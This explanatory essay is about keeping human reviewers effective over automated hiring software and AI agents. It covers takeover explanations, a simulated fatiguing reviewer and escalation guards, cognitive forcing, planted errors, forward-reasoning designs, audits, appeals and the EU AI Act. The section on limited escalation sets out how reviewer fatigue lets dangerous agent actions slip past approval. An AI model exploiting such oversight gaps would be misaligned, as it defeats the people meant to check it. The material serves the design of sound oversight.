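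Avetisyan and colleagues describe earlier studies that did measure driving, including one by Koo and others in which the car took control and braked for an obstacle. Drivers who heard both what the car was doing and why drove most safely, though hearing both also took the most mental effort. Drivers who heard only what it was doing drove worse, because they tried to take back control without understanding why it had braked. An incomplete explanation can therefore be harmful when someone has to act on it immediately.

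Later studies examine the takeover itself. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) relates drivers' situation awareness and spare mental capacity to their reaction times and driving quality, across three levels of traffic and three distracting tasks. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) varies where and when the request to take over appears. *Ozone* (2026) describes a simulator test of a more selective display, which uses eye tracking to estimate which hazards the driver has noticed and shows her the ones she has missed. The test involved only ten drivers, but the idea would suit office work too. A hiring system could record which pages the manager has opened and point out the relevant one she hasn't.

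An AI agent that stops halfway through a task could report what it has already changed, why it stopped and what decision it needs from the supervisor. The supervisor then wouldn't have to read the whole log. Such a report wouldn't help with silent errors, because the agent doesn't stop for those.

### Sending fewer cases to a tiring reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list all of an agent's possible actions in advance, so someone has to judge them while the agent works. Turan's model, published in June 2026, shows how sending a supervisor as many actions as possible could make an agent less safe. The model is a computer simulation of a reviewer who gets tired, and no human reviewers took part.

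The simulated reviewer recognises every dangerous action until the number of requests exceeds her capacity, C. After that, her reliability falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. At request number n, the chance that she recognises a dangerous action is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

A supervisor with a capacity of 25 recognises every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. She recognises 90% at the 30th request, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

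Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a day, ten of them dangerous. A guard, which is software that decides which actions need approval, can send the supervisor 10, 40 or all 100. The figures below are invented and assume that the guard picks out dangerous actions fairly well and that they arrive at regular intervals.

| Actions sent | Dangerous actions sent | Caught by reviewer | Missed by reviewer | Never sent | Total that get through |
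|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 4.0 | 0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 40 | 8 | 7.4 | 0.6 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 |

Sending the reviewer 40 actions is the safest of the three choices. With 10, the guard lets too many dangerous actions through without review, and with 100, the reviewer gets tired and misses nearly half of them. But if the guard chose the 40 at random, only four of the ten dangerous actions would reach her and about 6.4 would get through, more than if she reviewed all 100. Sending fewer actions therefore helps only if the guard's risk scores help identify the dangerous ones.

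Turan's simulation with the 125 coding actions showed the same pattern. At a capacity of 25, the fewest dangerous actions got through when the guard sent 64% of all actions to the reviewer: 42% got through, compared with 57% when it sent everything. At a capacity of 50, sending 72% worked best, and 22% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 39% when it sent everything. These rates are high partly because two thirds of the actions in the test needed approval or blocking, which would be very unusual on a normal working day.

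Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The formula also leaves out recovery, so breaks don't help the simulated reviewer. Nobody has fitted it to real people, and an employer can't use it to set a daily limit. The result is still a good reason to measure, before sending reviewers more cases, whether their detection rates fall during a shift.

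It is also not always clear which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer considered 87 of them safe, the "cautious" one only 45. A company that limits escalation has to decide whose view of risk the guard should follow.

### Making people think before they accept

A reviewer who receives fewer cases may still accept them at a glance. Cognitive forcing functions are steps that interrupt quick acceptance, such as the checklists and pauses doctors use before a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues tested three in their meal experiment, in which the AI was right 75% of the time. One group had to choose an answer before seeing the AI's, and could then change their own. A second group had to wait 30 seconds for the AI's answer, and a third saw it only if they clicked a button.

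The experiment included 199 people recruited online. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them. It covers the first part of the task, choosing the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI and explanation shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
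| Chose correctly overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people without AI still did much better on the cases the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people with forcing must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that they chose correctly in about 67% of those cases, compared with 72% when the explanation appeared at once. When Buçinca and colleagues also counted the choice of replacement, the reduction in overreliance was small and not statistically significant.

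When the AI erred in this experiment, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and left it off its list. This may be why only 8% of people who saw the list immediately chose correctly. People who had to study the photograph first had a better chance of noticing the missing ingredient, such as rice.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, though the evidence is mixed. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but their ratings for trust and willingness to use the system were only slightly lower, and those differences weren't significant. More clearly, people who trusted and liked their version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. That doesn't prove that forcing annoyed people, because those who followed the AI without much thought may have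 enjoyed the task more.

Forcing also seemed to help people who enjoy demanding mental work more than others. When the AI was wrong, the share of their answers that were completely correct rose from 2% to 11%. For everyone else, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

A later experiment, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), tested forcing on the plans that AI systems propose before carrying out a task. In it, 214 people completed writing tasks with AI help. Before reviewing the draft, some had to identify assumptions behind the AI's plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. Questioning the assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. Doing both may have been no better or even worse. Yet participants considered the "what if" questions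 more helpful, so an employer who asked staff which to use would probably choose the less effective one.

Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The meal experiment took 15 minutes on average, so it can't show whether people keep thinking during the pause after months of practice. A hiring manager could use a 30-second wait to answer email. For 4,000 applications, those waits would add up to 33 hours. Making her decide before she sees the software's answer would prevent some of this, but it would give much of the task back to her, and she could still enter a careless answer just to see the software's.

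### Planting errors for people to find

The low-prevalence effect, which makes people miss rare targets, is a serious problem at airports because hardly any passengers carry bombs. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people who search for rare targets look at fewer objects in each image and become less willing to report a target.

Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. As *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains, this makes threats more common and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get. Airports also use the results to measure each screener's performance, and those who fall below the standard have to take more training.

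Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets improve the detection of real ones. Students searched for a letter T among similar shapes. In the first experiment, the T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary images. Students found more of these targets when the researchers added 50 planted images with a T, each followed by feedback. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the share they found rose from 68% to about 76%. False alarms didn't increase, but they were so rare that the researchers couldn't calculate d′, a measure of how well people distinguish targets from non-targets.

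The benefit depended heavily on which targets the researchers planted. When people searched for both T and O but every planted target was a T, they became better at finding Ts and no better at finding Os. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked first at items that resembled the targets they had often seen, not because they looked at more items in each image. Feedback also helped, though people became better at finding the commonly planted target even without it.

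The main danger of planting errors in AI results is that the manager may learn to look for the wrong kind. An employer can easily change a date or a certificate, so the manager may learn to check those while the software's real errors are of another kind. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI errors may not resemble human ones and that reviewers may struggle to identify them. Errors that staff invent for a test could therefore be much easier to find than real ones. It would be safer to plant copies of errors the software has made, including omissions, and to update them whenever the software changes. This would still leave out the kinds of error that nobody has noticed yet.

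Planted errors must also be harmless if the reviewer misses them. A projected gun is harmless because it isn't in the bag, but a real applicant could lose a job over a planted "decline" that the reviewer missed. The system would have to remove every planted result before it took effect, and an agent's approval screen could show a planted command only if the agent had no way to run it.

Planting errors need not add much work. If 2 of 1,000 results are wrong, an employer would have to add about 50 planted errors to bring the share of wrong results up to 5%. But the reviewer might then reject more correct results as well. Students who can plainly see whether a shape is a T have little reason to raise a false alarm, but a reviewer who expects frequent errors could start to see them in borderline applications. As with any other change to her work, her employer should measure how often she rejects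 wrong results and how often she rejects correct ones.

### Training on the AI's mistakes

An employer could show people how the AI goes wrong before they start work, instead of testing them during it. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The AI was right about 80% of the reviews and highlighted the words that had influenced it. Participants first judged each review alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

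Most participants judged ten reviews, completed a training exercise and then judged another ten. In the exercise, they "debugged" eight of the AI's answers by correcting its highlights and saying whether its advice was right. After each one, they learned what they had missed. Half of the eight answers were wrong, and half of the explanations were useless for finding the right answer. A comparison group judged eight ordinary reviews instead, without feedback.

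| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were correct | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 34% | 28% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

People were less accurate after the training. They took less of the AI's good advice and were no better at resisting its bad advice, though only the drop in accuracy was clearly statistically significant. The same people were tested before and after the training, in a session that lasted 51 minutes on average, so fatigue may have contributed to the drop.

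He and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early made people underrate it. Participants had underestimated it from the start, guessing that it judged 5.8 of ten reviews correctly when it judged eight correctly. An exercise in which half the answers were wrong was unlikely to correct that. The hiring manager trusts her software too much, so more doubt might help her, but she would catch errors only if she knew when to doubt. Her training should include a realistic share of correct results and explain how to recognise the wrong ones.

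### What changes, and for how long

The measures affect different parts of the problem, and the evidence for them varies widely in quality.

| Measure | Inspection | Detection among inspected cases | False overrides | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Moves towards doubtful cases | A confidence notice made no clear difference | Unclear | Unknown |
| Explanations after an alert | Starts with the alert | Better awareness in short videos | Not measured | Unknown beyond one session |
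| Limited escalation | Falls on purpose | Higher in a simulation | Not simulated | Unknown |
| Cognitive forcing | Adds a pause or a step to each case | Less overreliance in some experiments | Probably a few more | Unknown beyond one session |
| Planted errors | No more items examined in the eye-tracking test | Better for the kinds planted | No increase in a simple search | Some support from airports |
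| Debugging exercise | Not tested, since everyone answered every case | No improvement | Probably more | Measured only straight afterwards |

Planted errors have the best evidence from actual workplaces. Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection rates in airports that had adopted threat image projection, which shows screeners planted threats, than in airports that hadn't, though the two groups may also differ in other ways, such as how well they train their staff. Screeners keep encountering planted threats throughout their time on the job, so the benefit doesn't depend on remembering a single lesson.

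Training probably also has to continue. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies showing that screeners need recurrent training to keep their detection rates high, and international rules require it. A hiring department that trained its reviewers only once, when it bought the software, would have little reason to expect the effect to last until the next wrong diploma.

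## Making errors easier to correct and less costly to miss

Under all these measures, the hiring manager still reads finished results and looks for the wrong ones. Her employer could instead change what the software produces, so that she takes part in the assessment, or make it possible to correct missed errors later.

### Reasoning forward from the evidence

Zhang and colleagues (2021) classify designs by the direction of the user's reasoning. A user who receives a finished output, such as "decline", reasons backward, trying to reconstruct the decision behind it. A user who reasons forward starts from the application and works towards a decision with the software's help. Zhang and colleagues argue that backward reasoning wastes effort because the person responsible has to repeat a decision the software has already made.

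Suppose a hospital has a model that can recognise tumours in images of tissue. One tool built on it reports "cancer" or "no cancer" for the whole image and highlights the areas that influenced the result. The physician has to decide whether to believe the diagnosis. Another tool marks regions that might contain a tumour, and the physician examines each one and makes the diagnosis herself. She isn't told whether the model classified a region as cancerous, or with how much confidence. Researchers have designed a tool of the second kind, which spares physicians from searching enormous images for small, rare structures.

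If the model mistakes harmless tissue for a tumour, the physician using the diagnostic version has to overturn a wrong diagnosis, while with the marking version she only spends a few seconds looking at a harmless spot. The designers of the marking version can therefore set the model to mark anything remotely suspicious, so that it misses very few tumours. The same setting would make the diagnostic version useless, because it would report cancer in many healthy patients.

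A tumour that the model doesn't mark is dangerous in both versions, so the design makes only false positives non-critical. A tool that marks anything suspicious also marks mostly harmless regions, and people tend to miss rare targets. The physician has more to do than someone approving diagnoses, but she could still start clicking through the regions without looking properly.

Other tools of this kind make errors easy to correct. Zhang and colleagues describe a translation program in which the user edits a phrase and the software retranslates the parts that depend on it. Another program suggests next steps to someone cleaning up a table of data, who can ignore a bad suggestion or adjust one that is nearly right. Zhang and colleagues claim that users of such tools are never out of the loop, because they move the task forward themselves. That is too optimistic, because a user like the drafter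 in the hiring department can still accept every suggestion without thinking.

### Pilots choosing where to land

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) compared backward and forward designs with 32 professional pilots, most of them first officers with about 2,500 flying hours. In a flight simulator, each pilot chose an alternative airport in three situations: an engine failure after take-off from Geneva, a passenger's heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the sudden closure of Hamburg airport about an hour before landing there.

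Each pilot used one of four versions of a tablet tool, with eight pilots per version. All four versions showed nearby airports on a map and in a table, with details such as runways, weather and distance.

- The plain version contained no AI and was available only once the problem had occurred.
- The recommending version also appeared only then. It suggested up to three airports and coloured any value that failed or barely met its criteria, to explain its ranking.
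- The continuous version was available throughout the flight. It used the same colours to point out possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, but never recommended one.
- The combined version gave continuous hints during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

The Hamburg closure tested how pilots handled a bad recommendation. The tool suggested Hanover, which is the usual alternative and has good connections to Hamburg. But all the other flights to Hamburg needed somewhere to land, so Hanover was filling up. The tool didn't consider traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it considered only what the table showed. The researchers counted it as overreliance if a pilot chose Hanover without considering traffic.

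| | Plain | Recommending | Continuous | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Rejected Hanover because of traffic | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Time saved after the engine failure, compared with the plain version | – | 85 seconds | 99 seconds | 119 seconds |

Only the recommending version led to significantly more overreliance than the plain one. This is good evidence that a recommendation can stop experts from considering something they otherwise would have. Two of the three pilots who ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options thought of the traffic, while none of the five who considered the recommendations did.

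The evidence that the continuous version solves this problem is much weaker. Only one more pilot thought of the traffic with it than with the recommending version, and the plain version had the best results of all. The colours may partly explain this. They marked slightly wet runways in red at several good alternatives, including Berlin. Pilots with the plain version hardly mentioned the wet runways. Some pilots who saw the red found it hard to ignore even though they knew the runways were safe, so a hint can bias a decision without recommending anything.

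Decision quality hardly differed in the other two situations. All but two pilots chose Paris Charles de Gaulle after the engine failure, and all but one chose Casablanca for the heart attack, whichever version they used.

The recommending version was no faster than the continuous one in any situation, because pilots spent the time they had saved on reviewing the recommendations. This was clearest after the heart attack. Pilots with the recommending version saw Casablanca at the top of the list and then had to check that it was suitable and that nothing else was better. Many pilots with the combined version had already picked Casablanca for an urgent landing, so the same recommendation simply confirmed their plan. Pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster on average, though with so few pilots the difference falls just short of statistical significance. After the Hamburg closure,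 when nobody was in a hurry, the versions took about the same time.

Continuous hints helped less when something interrupted the pilots' reasoning. After the engine failure, they first spent several minutes securing the engine, and by then the aircraft had moved so far that they had to get their bearings again. Before the Hamburg closure, they had mostly prepared for an urgent landing, but afterwards they needed an airport convenient for passengers. In both cases, their preparation no longer fitted the problem, and the researchers report that pilots tended to fall back on judging what the tool proposed.

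Thirty of the 32 pilots said the tool's greatest benefit was a quick overview of a lot of information. When they wanted an explanation, it was usually of what the tool's figures covered rather than how the AI worked. Seventeen had questions of the first kind, such as whether the fuel remaining at an airport included the final reserve, while three wondered why the tool had recommended a certain airport. A hiring manager might similarly get more from a note that "years of experience" excludes part-time work than from a description of the model.

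The pilots worked alone instead of in the usual crew of two, and they had the tool for only about 90 minutes. The study doesn't show whether continuous hints would keep them engaged after a year of uneventful flights.

### Evidence for and against the user's own idea

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes a forward design called evaluative AI, in which the software provides evidence instead of recommendations. It helps the user rule out unlikely options, then shows her the evidence for and against any option she chooses to examine, including those it rates as unlikely.

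Miller's example is a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The software highlights three plausible ones. The doctor suspects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, and selects it. She learns that the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back support her suspicion, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She might then look at the evidence for melanoma before she decides.

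The proposal builds on research showing that experts often think of a likely answer quickly and then test it. Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixed on one answer did poorly and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. Those who quickly chose a likely answer and then looked for evidence against it did best. Ordinary explanations don't support this process, because they usually justify the software's answer. According to Miller, cognitive forcing has the same weakness, since it delays the recommendation but still explains only that answer.

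In Palod and colleagues' experiment, the arguments for and against all concerned an answer the AI had already given. In Miller's design, the user chooses which answers to examine, so she has to think of at least one possibility herself. But Miller admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that his design is unlikely to reduce mental effort. He intends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, and accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions at scale. In hiring, it would suit choosing between the last five candidates better than initially sorting several thousand.

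In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on people reporting illegal posts on social media. EU law requires such reports to give reasons, so users have to work out which law a post may break. The 450 participants, recruited online in Germany, each read 12 posts, two of them illegal, and chose which legal provision applied. A third had no AI, a third saw one suggested provision with a short justification, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. In both AI groups, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. In the group that saw arguments for several provisions, the AI's error was to give stronger arguments for the wrong one.

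| | One suggestion with reasons | Arguments for and against several provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46% | 74% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 87% | 82% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The benefit depended on the kind of error. Some wrong suggestions were near misses, such as the law against inciting crimes in place of the law against hate speech. Others were related to the post but too broad, and some were irrelevant to it. According to the researchers' statistical model, showing the arguments made the odds of a correct answer about eleven times higher for near misses, about four times higher for overly broad suggestions, and if anything slightly lower for irrelevant ones, although the researchers write that the arguments helped with all three. Most people probably recognised an irrelevant suggestion as wrong in either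 format, which left little to improve. Near misses are harder to recognise, so the arguments seem to have helped most where people most needed help.

Participants' written reasons were no better with the arguments than with a single suggestion or no AI. When the AI's suggestion was too broad, participants with the arguments chose severe measures, such as removing the post, at least as often (92% compared with 82%, which could be chance). The researchers also excluded some participants for reporting harmless posts, so the results provide little evidence about false alarms.

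The arguments may also have made people about five percentage points less accurate when the AI was right. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but if it is real, it would matter a lot for reliable software, because people would do better overall with a single suggestion whenever the AI is wrong less than about 14% of the time. If 20 of 1,000 results were wrong, readers of the arguments would get about 15 of those 20 cases right, compared with 9 for readers of a single suggestion, but they would also make about 46 more mistakes on the other 980.

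### Correcting errors after the decision

A company can also accept that its reviewers will miss some errors and make those errors easier to correct. The simplest way is to let people undo a decision. If an agent edits a copy of a file, the original stays intact. If a company waits a week before sending a rejection, someone can reverse it in that time with little harm to the applicant. But undo only allows more time for correction, and someone still has to discover the error.

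Releasing decisions in stages limits how many people a faulty update affects before someone detects it. Suppose an update causes the hiring software to get 10% of results wrong instead of 1%. The company sends out the first 200 of 2,000 decisions, has an expert check 50 of those at random, and stops if three or more are wrong. If the expert recognises every error, she has about a 90% chance of stopping the faulty version, in which case roughly 20 applicants receive a wrong result instead of 200. At the old 1% error rate, she would hardly ever stop the release, so the check causes few false alarms but doesn't catch errors that occur at a low, steady rate.

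A sampling audit looks for these infrequent errors. The auditor takes a random sample of past decisions and reassesses the applications, preferably before seeing the software's results, so that she reasons from the application rather than back from the result. If she finds no errors among 300 results, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the results are wrong, provided that she would have recognised any errors in the sample.

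Explanations can help an auditor more than they help a supervisor. If an auditor finds two misread Portuguese diplomas in her sample, she can search the stored reasons to find every applicant the software rejected for an insufficient foreign qualification. She might find forty more such errors in an afternoon, without anyone rereading thousands of files. For the search to work, the stored reasons must be the software's real reasons, which isn't necessary when checking a single result. If the software attributed those rejections to a lack of experience, the search will miss the misread diplomas.

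Appeals let applicants help find errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rejections are wrong, and 40% of the wrongly rejected applicants appeal, compared with 4% of the others. The company receives 58 appeals, of which 20 are justified. The reviewer finds an error in about one file in three, compared with one in twenty among all rejections, so she is less likely to start confirming every rejection by habit. She also has a reason to look at each file, because the applicant has told her what may be wrong with it.

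The other 30 wrongly rejected applicants never write. Some may assume that the company was right, or not know that they can object, and these may well be the people with the least experience of such procedures. Whether an applicant can appeal also depends on the stated reason. She can dispute "no certificate", but not "other candidates were stronger", because she hasn't seen the other candidates. Nobody appeals against an undeserved invitation, so the company learns only about wrongful rejections this way.

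### Oversight and explanation in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats oversight by the user and explanation to the person affected separately. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, a category that includes most hiring software, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret outputs correctly, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions explicitly.

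Article 14 lists these abilities but doesn't set the share of errors an overseer has to catch. An approver with a clear manual, a reason beside every result and an override button may have everything on the list and still miss every error.

Article 86 gives people the right to ask an organisation to explain a decision that affects them. It covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system on the Act's Annex III list, which includes hiring systems. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must clearly explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human made the final decision.

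An explanation under Article 86 may lead someone to discover an error, but the article doesn't require anyone to look for one. The right depends on the applicant asking, and a company could comply by explaining wrong rejections clearly and accurately without correcting any of them. The right is still valuable because people have an interest in knowing why they didn't get a job, even if the decision was correct. But to find and correct its errors, a company also needs someone to compare the explanation with the file and a procedure for changing the decision.

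The two articles apply from different dates. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the sections of the Act that include Article 14 until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the December 2027 date covers AI used in employment. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, so it applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026.

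But many applicants may not benefit yet, because the amended Act contains a transitional rule for high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed sections take effect. The Act covers the operators of those systems only if the systems' design changes significantly after that date. "Operator" includes an organisation that uses a system as well as the company that developed it, according to the definitions in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Read literally, the rule exempts an employer from Article 86 as long as its hiring software was on the market before that date and hasn't changed significantly in design since. Public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether courts will read the rule this way, since doing so would leave a right that formally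 applies today with little effect.

### The cost of keeping people in the task

Forward reasoning gives up much of the time that automation saves. If the hiring manager needs six minutes to assess an application by herself, 4,000 applications take 400 hours. Software that marks the relevant passages in each file, without suggesting a result, might reduce this to two minutes each, or 133 hours in total. An approver who spends four seconds on each result finishes in under five hours. An employer who bought the software to avoid the work is unlikely to want a design that brings back a third of it.

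The comparison is a little unfair, because the approver does almost no checking in those five hours. A reviewer who properly examines each finished result might also need two minutes, in which case the forward design takes no extra time. How much time the forward design saves depends on which part of the task is slowest. With the tissue images, physicians spend most of their effort searching, which the software can do for them, and they can judge a marked region quickly. In hiring, the judgement itself may take longest. The pilots could follow continuous hints with little extra effort because they have to watch the flight anyway, but a hiring manager has other work between applications.

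A company could use different designs for different applications. It could let the software sort those that plainly meet or fail a formal requirement, audit a sample of them, and have people assess the doubtful ones from the beginning. This would also give the manager regular practice in assessing applicants. The company would still need the audit and the appeals because the software might wrongly classify some applications as clear.

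Agents that run for hours are harder to fit into this approach. If a person has to take part in every step, she can't do something else while the agent works, which is the main reason to use one. She could instead take part at a few points, for example by choosing a supplier after the agent has collected offers and presented the evidence. But she would return to the task after an interruption of perhaps two hours. In the study of pilots, an interruption of several minutes was enough to make them start from the tool's proposals again, although they had been preparing for the decision just before. Someone returning to an agent after a longer break is at least as likely to do the same. And an error in how the agent collected the offers may no longer be visible when she compares them.

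Some actions can't be undone, such as sending a confidential file to a competitor or injecting a drug into a patient. Staged release can reduce the number of people harmed, and an audit can prevent a repetition, but neither helps the first victim. A delay before the action makes some of these mistakes correctable, as when an email program holds a message for thirty seconds, but only if someone notices the mistake in that time. An organisation can also prevent the agent from taking such actions, or have a person work through the decision from the evidence and then carry out the action herself.

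If an agent must take irreversible actions itself, the organisation must again rely on someone to notice mistakes beforehand. The organisation can make all other actions reversible, so that this person has only a few to approve. But it has to know in advance which actions are irreversible, and that isn't always obvious.
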